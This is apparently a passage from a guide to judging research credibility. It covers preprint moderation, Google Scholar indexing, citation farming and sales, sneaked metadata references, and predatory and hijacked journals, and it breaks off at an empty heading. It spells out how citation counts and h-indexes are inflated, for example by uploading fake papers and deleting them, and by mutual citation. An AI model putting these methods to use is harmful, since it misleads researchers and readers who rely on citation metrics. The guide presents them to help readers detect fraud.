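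Dietterich also wrote that after the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier that arXiv requires this only in some cases, and typically drops the condition after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report ones that got through. Sigurðsson said the detection tools are hard to test and deploy because they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026), one critic questioned whether arXiv could enforce the rule on such a scale.

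The ban normally applies to everyone listed as an author, but Sigurðsson pointed out that some of them may never have agreed to be listed. In several cases, people with no connection to a large scientific collaboration have submitted a paper in its name without telling its members. arXiv treats this as serious misconduct, but evidently doesn't always hear about it in advance. A well-known name in the author list is therefore worth checking against that person's own website.

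arXiv's latest change, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. Gault (2026) gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with total submissions only doubling.

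Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, so other people's papers wait for days or weeks. The cap should help with those authors. Rejected papers count towards it, as Avasthi notes, so someone with ten weak papers has to choose which two to try. But someone with a single weak paper loses nothing by submitting it. The cap also applies only to the person who submits, and telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit.

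arXiv nevertheless received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4 per cent more than in September. Perhaps most of the growth comes from people who post only one or two papers a month, or perhaps co-authors have already started taking turns. One month of figures can't settle it, and the total might have been higher still without the cap.

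### SocArXiv and the archives for machine-written papers

Moderators at SocArXiv, the social-science service on OSF, read papers before they appear and aim to do so within three days. Under the service's *Moderation Policy* (2025), the submitting author must link a public ORCID profile with a matching name, and moderators run a quick internet search to see whether somebody else has claimed the work. They reject papers that contain plagiarism or fake references, seem meant to inflate citation counts, or don't claim to add anything new. According to the policy, moderators don't vet papers for accuracy.

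A paper that SocArXiv rejects stays on OSF, but without the SocArXiv label. A paper with an OSF link may therefore have failed moderation or never gone through it, so readers should check whether one of the preprint services accepted it.

In November 2025 SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy on AI. During the pause they turned away tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI, among other things, whatever their quality. An AI safety paper from that winter may therefore be missing from SocArXiv for reasons unrelated to its merit. The new policy commits SocArXiv to human judgement over automated systems. That approach is nearly the opposite of Zenodo's, and is probably practical only because SocArXiv's scope is so much narrower.

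Cohen suggests that people submitting machine-written work might be more comfortable at aiXiv, which accepts papers produced by language models. GenRxiv, which opened in 2026, is also for research that AI wrote or helped to write. It requires human authors with ORCID numbers, who must confirm that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy. They don't have to explain which parts the AI did, and they can tell an AI agent to read the site's instructions and prepare the manuscript. GenRxiv's sample record, a mock preprint of Aristotle's *History of Animals*, has an ARK, another type of persistent identifier, instead of a DOI.

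These archives have one advantage for readers, who can tell from the site's name that AI was involved. However, the accuracy check is only a promise by the author, and authors who want to hide their use of AI have good reason to post elsewhere.

### The case for light screening

Repositories could check more than they do, but stricter checks have costs, and some of them fall on people with good work to share.

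One cost is speed. Preprints exist so that researchers can read new results without waiting months for a journal, and Inside Higher Ed's critic observed that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. Avasthi thinks that the cap gets this backwards. With AI tools and automated labs, one person can now go from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Under the cap, the amount of science that arXiv releases each month depends on how much time its volunteers have. (Avasthi disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had organised the post from a rant.)

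Avasthi has a point that productive, honest researchers may now have to hold papers back. But they also had to wait days or weeks for a moderator while poor papers filled the queue. Unless arXiv finds many more volunteers or much better software, some submitters will have to wait, and a limit on each submitter at least spreads the delay more evenly.

arXiv's endorsement requirement is easy to meet for a doctoral student, who can ask a supervisor, and much harder for someone who works alone and knows nobody in the field. An independent researcher complained about this to arXiv in January 2026 and proposed a provisional route for newcomers, with arXiv reviewing their papers itself. By the researcher's account, arXiv didn't address the substance of the complaint and replied that it could not make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The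 researcher then published the complaint as an *Open Letter* (2026) on Zenodo, which requires no endorsement. Plenty of AI safety research comes from people outside universities, so a missing arXiv listing can reflect an author's lack of contacts more than any fault in the paper.

Zenodo is reluctant to remove papers whose ideas most experts reject, because speculative or flawed claims can still be part of a scientific debate, and removing them too freely could limit academic freedom. It handles these cases separately from spam. If a disputed paper has some basis in research, Zenodo may remove it, or may leave it up with a label and links to any peer reviews. This seems a sensible policy for an archive, but readers can't tell from a paper's presence on Zenodo which side of a dispute is right.

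### Which errors each check can catch

Suppose a paper on one of these sites reports that a new training method halves how often an AI model deceives its users. The author or the references might not exist. The experiment might never have happened. Or the author might have run it honestly but tested the model on questions much like those used in training, so that the improvement disappears on new ones.

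| Check | What it can catch | What it will usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement, ORCID or institutional email | Throwaway accounts, newcomers with no grasp of the field | False results from a real researcher, co-authors who never agreed |
| Zenodo's spam classifier | Advertising, junk uploads, suspicious accounts | A well-described paper with invented data |
| Search for fake references and leftover model text | AI output that nobody read | AI output that somebody tidied up |
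| Quick look by a specialist | Papers in the wrong field, summaries with nothing new, obvious blunders | Invented experiments, poor measurements, mistakes in code |
| Cap on submissions | Mass posting by one person | A single bad paper |
| Proof of earlier peer review | Whatever the outside reviewers caught | Whatever they missed |

The flawed test in the example would probably pass every check in the table except the one in the last row, though a moderator might catch the flaw by luck. Finding it would require comparing the training questions with the test questions and, ideally, running the model again on new ones. That would take a specialist hours or days, and arXiv's moderators had more than 40,000 submissions to handle in September 2026.

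## How Google Scholar and citation graphs admit papers and count citations

An author whose paper arXiv has declined can still get it into Google Scholar. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, the author can do this by posting the paper on a personal website as a searchable PDF of at most 5 MB. The PDF should have the title in large type at the top of the first page, the authors' names just below it, and a section headed "References" or "Bibliography" at the end. Once a publications page links to the file, Google Scholar's software should normally find it within several weeks.

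### How Google Scholar reads a paper

Programs called crawlers follow links and download files, and others called parsers identify each paper's title, authors, date and references. A website can supply the title, authors and date in meta-tags, which are labels in the page's code that readers don't see. Without these tags, the parser uses the layout, taking the largest type at the top of the first page as the title and the slightly smaller type next to it as the authors.

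Under Google Scholar's content rules, a site should consist mainly of scholarly articles, which can include drafts, theses and technical reports but not news, editorials or book reviews. The rules restrict the kind of document but not its quality, and the software doesn't enforce them very well. Richardson (2024), in *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry*, mentions that Google Scholar has indexed school cafeteria menus.

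The parser also tries to match the items in a paper's reference list to other papers, and these matches produce the citation counts. Google Scholar warns that nobody enters or corrects the references by hand and that the software will get some of them wrong.

According to its *Publisher Support* page, Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work, adds up the citations to all of them and shows the publisher's version first if it has the full text. This is mostly sensible, but the count beside a peer-reviewed article may include citations to a draft that no reviewer had seen. The count also affects the order of search results, so inflating a paper's citations makes the paper easier to find.

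Google Scholar can list a work it has no file for if another paper cites it. This helps with old books that nobody has put online. But in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted references to papers that nobody had written, and Google Scholar created entries for those papers and counted the citations to them, so a title in the search results doesn't prove that the paper exists.

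Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but updates to papers already in its index usually take six to nine months, or even years on very large websites. A corrected author list or date could take as long to appear.

### Selective databases and open graphs

Scopus and Web of Science, the two main subscription databases, select which journals to cover, and each journal decides which papers to publish. An independent board reviews the journals for Scopus. A listing in either database means that somebody assessed the journal and that the journal accepted the paper, so it is a much stronger sign of credibility than a Google Scholar listing.

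Open citation graphs, such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, are harder to classify because their contents vary. OpenAlex and the commercial service Dimensions use the metadata that publishers deposit with Crossref, including reference lists. Microsoft Academic Graph, which held more than 200 million papers before Microsoft retired it at the end of 2021, left out citations from documents on ResearchGate or OSF. Semantic Scholar had not included the backdated Zenodo records by May 2026.

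Literature-mapping tools draw part of such a graph around a paper the user picks. A tool can place two papers close together because many later papers cite both of them (co-citation) or because the two papers cite many of the same works (bibliographic coupling). Neither measure shows whether the papers are right. A map also reproduces any errors in the graph. If the graph lacks a paper, the map can't show it. References to invented works add phantom papers and false links, which distort both measures, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out. A paper may be near the middle of a map because it is important or because its author arranged a lot of citations.

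### Inflating the h-index

Most people who have tested Google Scholar report their results with the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. An author's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but only three have at least five. Google Scholar also shows an i10-index, the number of an author's papers with at least ten citations.

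Google Scholar has shown citation counts on public author profiles since 2011. In spring 2012, three Spanish researchers set out to inflate their own counts, an attempt they described in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013). Cyril Labbé had already fooled the service in 2010, when he used computer-generated papers to make a non-existent researcher, Ike Antkare, one of the most cited scientists in the world. The Spanish group wanted to show that citation counts could be inflated without special software. In less than half a day, they copied text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents by a made-up author, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for an expected 774 citations.

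They put the documents on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May.

| Author | Citations before and after | h-index before and after | i10-index before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

The totals include a few real citations from the same weeks. Torres-Salinas's citations nearly doubled, but the h-index rose by only two because the documents cited every paper equally. A paper with no citations that gained six was still short of the 11 it needed to count toward the higher index. Citing only papers just below that threshold would have raised the h-index more for the same effort. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact*, a study of researchers whose citations rise unusually fast,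 lists this kind of targeting among the ways to game the index, but notes that some of these researchers may just be very good.

In the experiment, 47 researchers gained citations, many of them co-authors who had no part in it, so an inflated count doesn't prove that the author did anything wrong. One paper in *Nature* and one in *The Lancet* also gained citations. The six documents would also have distorted a map based on co-citation, because the 129 papers they cited make 8,256 pairs and each pair would have gained six co-citations.

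Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas deleted the documents on 17 May, but the false records and citations were still there when they published their first account, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), on 29 May. Two days later Google removed Pantani-Contador and took down the three researchers' profiles for some weeks. An earlier test paper, which the account hadn't mentioned, stayed in the index for weeks longer. Google was evidently reacting to the publicity and hadn't detected the fraud on its own.

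About a decade later the method still worked, and ChatGPT could now write the papers. Ibrahim and colleagues generated 20 papers on fake news under the name of an invented author at an invented university. They couldn't get past arXiv's checks on new authors, but two other preprint sites, Authorea and OSF, accepted the papers after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them at once. Google Scholar then listed the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, enough to rank 36th among the most cited researchers on fake news.

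The generated papers cited only work by the same invented author. If each of the 20 cites the other 19, then

20 × 19 = 380 citations.

Each of the 20 papers receives 19 citations, one from each of the others, so the h-index is 19. In general, *n* papers that all cite one another produce *n*(*n* − 1) citations and an h-index of *n* − 1, so 40 papers would produce 1,560 citations and an h-index of 39. Ibrahim and colleagues don't give this calculation, and citations to their unwritten papers also counted towards the total, so the actual breakdown may have been messier.

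Excluding self-citations would have reduced the author's count to zero. But a cheat can avoid this by putting other names on the citing papers, as the Spanish group did with Pantani-Contador.

Two weeks after the papers went online, Authorea deleted them along with the author's account, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar. A cheat can therefore upload fake papers, wait for Google Scholar to count their references and then delete the papers. Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at five real authors with very suspicious profiles, and found that 32 per cent of the articles citing them had disappeared from the sites that had hosted them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the sites or the uploaders had removed the articles. A journal published the study in 2025 under a new title, *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

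In July 2024 Richardson and a colleague, Nick Wise, copied this upload-and-delete method from a company that was selling citations, and used it to inflate the citation count of Larry, a cat belonging to Richardson's grandmother. They generated 12 nonsense mathematics papers under the name Larry Richardson, and 12 more that each cited all of Larry's. They expected 144 citations but got 132, with an h-index of 11, because Google Scholar missed the citations for one paper. The work took about an hour, plus two weeks of waiting. Google removed Larry's papers within a week of the announcement, but left the fake papers that cited the company's customers.

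### Citations for sale

Ibrahim and colleagues also bought 50 citations for their invented author, for $300. The seller asked for up to 45 days and delivered the citations within 40, in five papers. Four of the papers appeared in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, though the invented author's subject was fake news. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the main text.

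Citations can be bought for $6 each, so a count in the dozens is weak evidence by itself. The same seller offered placement in 22 journals, 14 of them in Scopus, so bought citations can reach selective databases too, though these databases do seem to filter out a lot of them. For the five suspicious authors, the citation count for their best year was 96 per cent lower in Scopus than in Google Scholar, compared with 43 per cent lower for similar authors with ordinary profiles. Ibrahim and colleagues picked those five because they were extreme, so a more careful cheat might not stand out as much.

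To find citations that arrive in bulk, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a *c*²-index, the largest number *n* for which *n* papers each cite an author at least *n* times. By the arithmetic above, their invented author would score 19, and all 380 citations would come from papers that each cite the author at least 19 times. Some Nobel laureates score above 40 because other researchers often cite many of their papers together. But these bulk citations made up at most a fifth of the total for any laureate or other highly cited scientist in the comparison. Calculating these figures from Google Scholar is laborious because it lists the papers that cite a work but not the works that a paper cites.

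Much of the trade happens on ResearchGate, which keeps its own citation counts. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, describe a cluster of thin, repetitive papers about AI and hacking that kept citing the same people. To test how easily such a paper could raise someone's count, they had ChatGPT write one that cited at least three of the suspect papers. Notices on the title page and at the end said it was generated for research. ResearchGate accepted it, and the suspect papers' citation counts rose within 24 hours. Al-Sinani and Mitchell acknowledge that they tested only one paper over a short period, and somebody else could have uploaded another paper citing the same work that day. The test does show that a paper openly labelled as fake can get onto the site.

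Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) began a larger study, *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, after one of the researchers found an article on Google Scholar that somebody had falsely published under their name. They traced it to five ResearchGate accounts with invented owners and collected 2,988 papers from those accounts. About 1,000 seemed to exist to boost citations. The rest were there to make the accounts look respectable, and included real older papers that the accounts had apparently re-uploaded to claim co-authorship.

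Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with identical reference lists, which honest researchers rarely produce even when they work on the same problem. On ResearchGate they found 240 groups of such papers, or 80 per 1,000 papers. One author had received 224 of 436 citations from these papers, and another 22 of 27, though some authors may have been cited only as camouflage. A collection of almost 35,000 physics papers contained 309 groups, mostly small, or about 9 per 1,000 papers.

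Erdoğan and colleagues captured only about a quarter of the references because of the way ResearchGate loads its pages. They worry that they missed suspicious citations, but some of the 240 groups may also be false matches, with lists that look identical only because the parts that differ are missing. The physics data have a similar problem because they leave out references to papers outside the collection.

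Some conference papers have cited these uploads. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes one that cited an unfinished ResearchGate manuscript with empty figures. Somebody had uploaded the manuscript on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

### Sneaked references

*Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) reports citations that readers of an article couldn't see because they existed only in its metadata. A publisher that deposits an article's reference list with Crossref can add references that aren't in the article. Crossref passes on what it receives and states in its documentation, "We don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way." Dimensions and other services then collect the list and count the extra citations.

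The investigation began with a journal article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. Google Scholar showed no citations for it. Most of the 107 came from three journals run by one Indian publisher, and the articles that supposedly cited the paper didn't mention it. For one of those articles, the PDF listed seven references and the Crossref record listed 47. Dimensions listed 13, none of which were among the seven in the PDF.

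Besançon and colleagues compared the number of references in each article with the number listed for it at Crossref. Of the 65,836 references that the three journals had deposited, at least 5,978, or 9 per cent, were sneaked, and they mainly benefited two authors. The true number could be higher, because this comparison can't detect a publisher swapping a real reference for a false one.

In the next, much bigger case, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, counted at least 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records from the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, about 29 per record. All of them cited articles in that same journal. Someone had noticed that an article from April 2024 had 237 citations by July. Another article had 6,059 sneaked citations, more than twice the number of manipulated records, so some records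 must have cited it repeatedly. Dimensions listed about 1,700 citations for that article and OpenAlex about 1,800, perhaps because they count each citing paper only once. Besançon and colleagues see no reason to blame the article's authors.

This time they compared the references themselves, not just the length of the lists. They first looked for extra items after the last reference in the PDF, then separately searched the PDF's whole text for each reference in the Crossref record. The two methods gave the same result for 2,953 of 3,186 articles, and their totals differed by less than 1 per cent. Crossref can't easily run such a check itself because it never receives the article.

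Google Scholar extracts references from the papers themselves, which seems to make it less exposed to this trick but makes it more exposed to fake papers. A large gap between an article's citation counts in Google Scholar and in Dimensions or OpenAlex is therefore worth checking, whichever is higher, though ordinary differences in coverage can also cause one. Dimensions also missed genuine references, failing to record at least 36,939 that appeared in articles in the three Indian journals.

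### Whether the services have tightened

Google Scholar doesn't seem to have become much harder to manipulate. Richardson (2025) reports in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that a seller on WhatsApp was offering 100 Google Scholar citations for $300 in April 2025. The seller that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with in 2023 had quoted $500 for 100. Two sellers are limited evidence, but the price would probably have risen if the work had become difficult.

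The WhatsApp advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer whose citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many of these citations came from two fake journals, one of which had published an article about ChatGPT dated 2015. Google Scholar had indexed the journals through PhilPapers, a catalogue of philosophy papers. PhilPapers removed everything from both journals within about a week of Richardson's post. Other citations came from journals in Web of Science, whose publishers included Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature. Richardson thinks Google should remove citation figures from author profiles.

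In 2026, Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, discovered another network while checking Google Scholar to see who had cited her, according to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*. She found preprints that listed non-existent authors and contained other people's research, reworded with language models. One had got past the staff at SSRN. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the researchers who gained the most citations deny any involvement and say they reported the articles to publishers themselves. Elsewhere, sellers offer guaranteed citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a 2026 blog post from ALPSP, a publishers' association.

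These cases can't show how many fakes Google Scholar now rejects, because people notice only the ones it admits. In 2024, the people who discovered sneaked references wrote in ASBMB Today that the faulty metadata from the first case had apparently been fixed, though perhaps too late. The larger case was already under way by then.

### What wide coverage finds

Google Scholar's openness also makes it useful. Comparisons cited in *Iranian Scientometrics; Dataset on universities, professors and articles* found that it captures about 95 per cent of the citations in Scopus and 92 per cent of those in Web of Science. It also indexes preprints and accepted articles months before the subscription databases do. The Iranian dataset uses Google Scholar partly because its compilers had no access to Scopus or Web of Science, and partly because Google Scholar covers research in Persian much better.

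Databases that select journals, such as Scopus, tend to miss good AI safety papers that their authors posted on arXiv and never sent to a journal. A paper's absence from Scopus is therefore weak evidence about its quality. A reader who searched only selective databases would see fewer fake papers but also less of the field.

Citation data contain errors even without any cheating. One review of earlier studies, which the Iranian dataset cites, put Google Scholar's median error rate at 14.6 per cent, with some rates above 50 per cent. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* found papers with citations dated before the papers were published. UCI Libraries' *Citation Search* guide advises people to use Google Scholar only alongside other methods.

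Even so, Google Scholar and Scopus rank researchers in much the same order, with correlations of roughly 0.88 to 0.93 in studies cited by the Iranian dataset. Errors and fakes evidently don't swamp the real citations of most established researchers. This is less reassuring for someone judging a single new paper, because a $300 package of 50 citations would take a paper with ten citations to 60.

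## How predatory journals imitate peer review

Publication in a journal usually implies that a paper has been peer reviewed, while posting a preprint does not. Predatory journals charge authors for publication but don't do the review it implies. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, describe a breast cancer patient they call Jane, who had exhausted the standard treatments. An alternative-medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions, and it gave them both hope. Jane's son-in-law, who co-wrote *Predatory journals*, recognised the journal as predatory, so probably nobody had checked the article's claims.

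### Where the line falls

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, popularised the term "predatory journal" and kept a public list of suspect publishers until 2017. Other people wrote more than 90 checklists for identifying such journals, often with conflicting criteria. In April 2019, 43 researchers, publishers, funders, librarians and patient representatives met in Ottawa and defined predatory journals and publishers as "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They named four characteristics: false or misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency, and aggressive, indiscriminate requests for papers. The definition joins these with "and/or", so it's unclear how many a journal must have to count as predatory.

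Grudniewicz and colleagues' definition of a predatory journal leaves out the quality of peer review, which they call their most controversial omission. They left it out because many legitimate journals keep reviewers' reports private, so outsiders can't tell how good the reviewing was. They also left out intent to deceive, because it is hard to prove. Researchers therefore have to identify predatory journals by other practices that are easier to see.

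Some participants disliked the word "predatory" because it implies that every author is a victim, when some knowingly pay for an extra line on their CV. The group kept the word because people already knew it.

### From invitation to invoice

Predatory journals often start by sending a researcher, sometimes one in the wrong field, a flattering email that promises fast publication. When the researcher submits a manuscript, the journal accepts it, perhaps after asking for formatting changes. The fee may come as a surprise. Aline Noutcha, a biologist in Nigeria, submitted a study of mosquitoes to a journal whose publisher mentioned no fees on its website. After accepting the paper, the journal asked her for $150, which it described as a 50 per cent discount.

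The journal then posts the article with the usual markers of credibility. It includes an ISSN, a number that identifies a journal or other serial publication but is not evidence of its quality. It may also include a DOI, though some journals print unregistered strings in place of real DOIs. The website may claim a listing in well-known databases and an impact factor, which is the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. The company behind Web of Science issues the official figure, but other companies issue fake ones.

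A predatory publisher can also buy a journal that already has the markers of credibility. *How Frequently Are Articles in Predatory Open Access Journals Cited* (Björk, Kanto-Karvonen and Harviainen, 2020) describes the case of *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology*, a Canadian journal with a genuine impact factor and a place in Web of Science. An unknown company bought it, charged authors $1,200 and dropped peer review. The journal published 63 articles in 2013 and more than 1,000 in 2014.

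### Bohannon's fake cancer drug

For a 2013 article in *Science* called *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, the journalist John Bohannon tested how journals reviewed papers. He wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. He invented the authors and their African institutes, and used a computer program to swap in different chemicals, lichens and cells to produce a separate version for each of 304 open-access publishers.

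Any competent reviewer should have rejected the paper. It claimed that higher doses had a stronger effect, but its first graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells were exposed to a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and the untreated cells weren't. The paper also claimed, based on a second experiment, that the chemical made radiation more effective, but the comparison cells received no radiation.

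Of the 304 journals, 157 accepted the paper and 98 rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 hadn't decided. Only 106 of the 255 journals that reached a decision showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70 per cent of those accepted it anyway. About 83 others accepted it with no visible review. Reviewers commented on the paper's scientific problems in only 36 cases, and in 16 of those the editors still accepted it.

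Beall's list did fairly well as a warning, since 82 per cent of the publishers on it that reached a decision accepted the paper. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) was supposed to list credible journals, yet 45 per cent of its publishers accepted the paper too. Bohannon had picked only English-language journals with standard publication fees, so that figure doesn't describe the whole directory, but a DOAJ listing was clearly weak evidence of careful review at the time.

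The experiment can't show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals, because Bohannon sent the paper only to open-access ones. He accepted this limitation when Retraction Watch raised it in *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Even journals from the famous publishers Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer accepted the paper, while *PLOS ONE*, which critics had accused of poor quality control, asked about research ethics and then rejected it on scientific grounds.

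### Which features separated the journals

*Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* (Shamseer, Moher and colleagues, 2017) compares the websites of 93 journals from Beall's list with those of 99 open-access and 100 subscription journals presumed legitimate. The data are from 2014 and 2015.

| Feature | Predatory | Open access | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it uses peer review | 96% | 100% | 92% |
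| Has an ISSN that the researchers could find | 98% | 96% | 72% |
| Names an editor-in-chief | 76% | 83% | 91% |
| Claims an official impact factor | 23% | 38% | 80% |
| Promotes the Index Copernicus Value, which the study calls bogus | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Editors' link to the journal seems genuine | 27% | 97% | 100% |
| Mentions the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | 14% | 78% | 33% |
| Has a retraction policy | 13% | 44% | 68% |
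| Has spelling or grammar errors on its homepage | 66% | 6% | 3% |
| Median publication fee, where stated | $100 | $1,866 | $3,000 |

A marker's likelihood ratio can also show how well it separates legitimate journals from predatory ones. Of the legitimate open-access journals, 100 per cent said they used peer review, compared with 96 per cent of the predatory ones, a ratio of about 1.04. The ratio for having an ISSN was about 0.98, so ISSNs were very slightly more common among predatory journals. Genuine editors were a much better marker, found at 97 per cent of legitimate journals and 27 per cent of predatory ones, a ratio of about 3.6. The researchers checked whether editors were genuine by searching online for the editor-in-chief and two other people named on the journal's site. This marker is harder to fake because a journal can add any name to its site but can't as easily get that person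 to list the journal on their own profile.

These ratios probably overstate how well the better markers identify predatory journals. Beall had used some of the same features to choose journals for his list, which guaranteed some of the difference between the groups. The assessors also generally knew which group a journal belonged to. Publishers can easily fix some features once people start checking for them. A language model can correct the spelling on a homepage or write a retraction policy in seconds.

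### How often other researchers cite the articles

Björk and colleagues took one 2014 article from each of 250 journals on the list of suspect journals that the company Cabells launched in 2017. They counted the articles' citations in Google Scholar five years later and did the same for 250 random articles from journals in Scopus. The articles from the suspect journals averaged 2.6 citations, and 57 per cent had none. The Scopus articles averaged 18.1, and 9 per cent had none.

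The two groups differed in citation counts, but their authors also differed in country and field, which could explain some of the gap. Ten articles received almost half of the suspect journals' citations. Björk and colleagues examined those ten and concluded that at least four came from journals that didn't belong on the list. Leaving out the four lowered the average to 2.1.

A low citation count suggests that an article had little influence, not that it was wrong. An author in a hurry may send good work to a predatory journal. Björk and colleagues describe a study in which nursing researchers read 358 articles from predatory journals in their field. They rated 171 as poor, 169 as average and 13 as excellent, and judged about 5 per cent potentially harmful to patients or others.

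The more recent *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* examined 26 medical journals from one predatory publisher and found that articles in Web of Science had cited 31 per cent of their 3,671 papers at least once. The number of articles citing them rose from 64 in 2014 to 665 in 2022. Some of that growth probably occurred because there were more papers to cite, but the citations show that unreviewed claims can enter the reference lists of selective journals.

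### Hijacked journals

Some fraudsters copy an existing journal's markers instead of building up their own. *Journal hijacking* (Abalkina, 2025) describes two methods. Some hijackers put up a website under a real journal's title and ISSN, which works best if the real journal appears only in print or in a local language. Others register a web address that the journal has let lapse. After the *Russian Law Journal* ceased publication, somebody took over its old address and accepted hundreds of papers in many disciplines, and Web of Science indexed them.

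Abalkina told Retraction Watch that their joint list of hijacked journals had grown from a little over 100 entries in May 2022 to more than 400. She estimated that some of these journals earned over $1 million within several months.

Selective databases are vulnerable to hijacked journals because they approve a journal and then index articles published under its name. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, found 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed papers from 33 of them, linked to the fake websites of 23, and done both for 11. Scopus has more than 27,000 active journals, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024), so the problem affects about one in 400. A Scopus listing is still good evidence that a journal is real, though less so for the small, niche titles that hijackers prefer. Scopus responded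 to the hijacking by deleting all its links to journal homepages, according to Seadle, in *Hijackers target Scopus*. By then, other databases, including a World Health Organization collection on COVID-19, had imported hijacked journals' papers from Scopus.

Hijackers often print fake DOIs that start with 12, 16 or 20, whereas real ones start with 10. But Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers* (2024) reported that a company called Springer Global Publications, which has no connection to Springer Nature, had joined Crossref and registered working DOIs for papers in 13 cloned journals. Abalkina says the cloned pages were identical to the originals apart from a slightly different web address. Anyone who clicked one of these DOIs would have landed on what looked like a major publisher's website. The company denied cloning the journals.

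### How lists and membership rules responded

Crossref suspended Springer Global Publications within days of the report and expelled it in February 2025. Crossref rarely expels members for breaking its terms. Its public list of such expulsions had only 17 entries in November 2025, going back to 2019. Nine were the publisher OMICS, which had lost a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, and organisations connected to it. Crossref also turns away few applicants. Its *ISR part two* reports that Crossref admitted 2,322 members in the year to October 2022 and declined 39 applications, 34 of them effectively from one organisation that it had already expelled.

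New rules may make it easier for Crossref to expel members. In its draft *Member Practices*, Crossref tells members not to claim independent peer review that they don't carry out, invent an impact factor, falsely claim a DOAJ listing or register DOIs for cloned journals. A journal without peer review can still join if it says so. Crossref (2026) consulted on the draft until October and planned to publish the final version in December 2026. It still won't assess the quality of members' work or get involved in individual breaches. If Crossref enforces the rules, a DOI could become slightly better evidence that the publisher isn't a known fraud, but no better evidence about the paper.

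DOAJ tightened its criteria after Bohannon's experiment and made every journal already in the directory apply again. Cabells kept adding to its list of suspected predatory journals, which reached 20,274 by the end of January 2026, according to Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone* (2026). That is about twice as many as in 2019, but the number of predatory journals hasn't necessarily doubled. Cabells recently upgraded the technology it uses to add titles, and ECOOM, a Flemish research-monitoring centre, noticed multiple duplicates in the 2024 version of the list.

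Software can screen journals faster than people can, but it makes many mistakes. The University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1000 questionable scientific journals* (2025) describes how researchers trained an AI tool on DOAJ's past decisions and used it to examine nearly 15,200 open-access journals. The tool flagged more than 1,400. After experts reviewed a sample, the researchers estimated that about 350 of the flagged journals, roughly one in four, were probably legitimate.

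### Poor but honest journals

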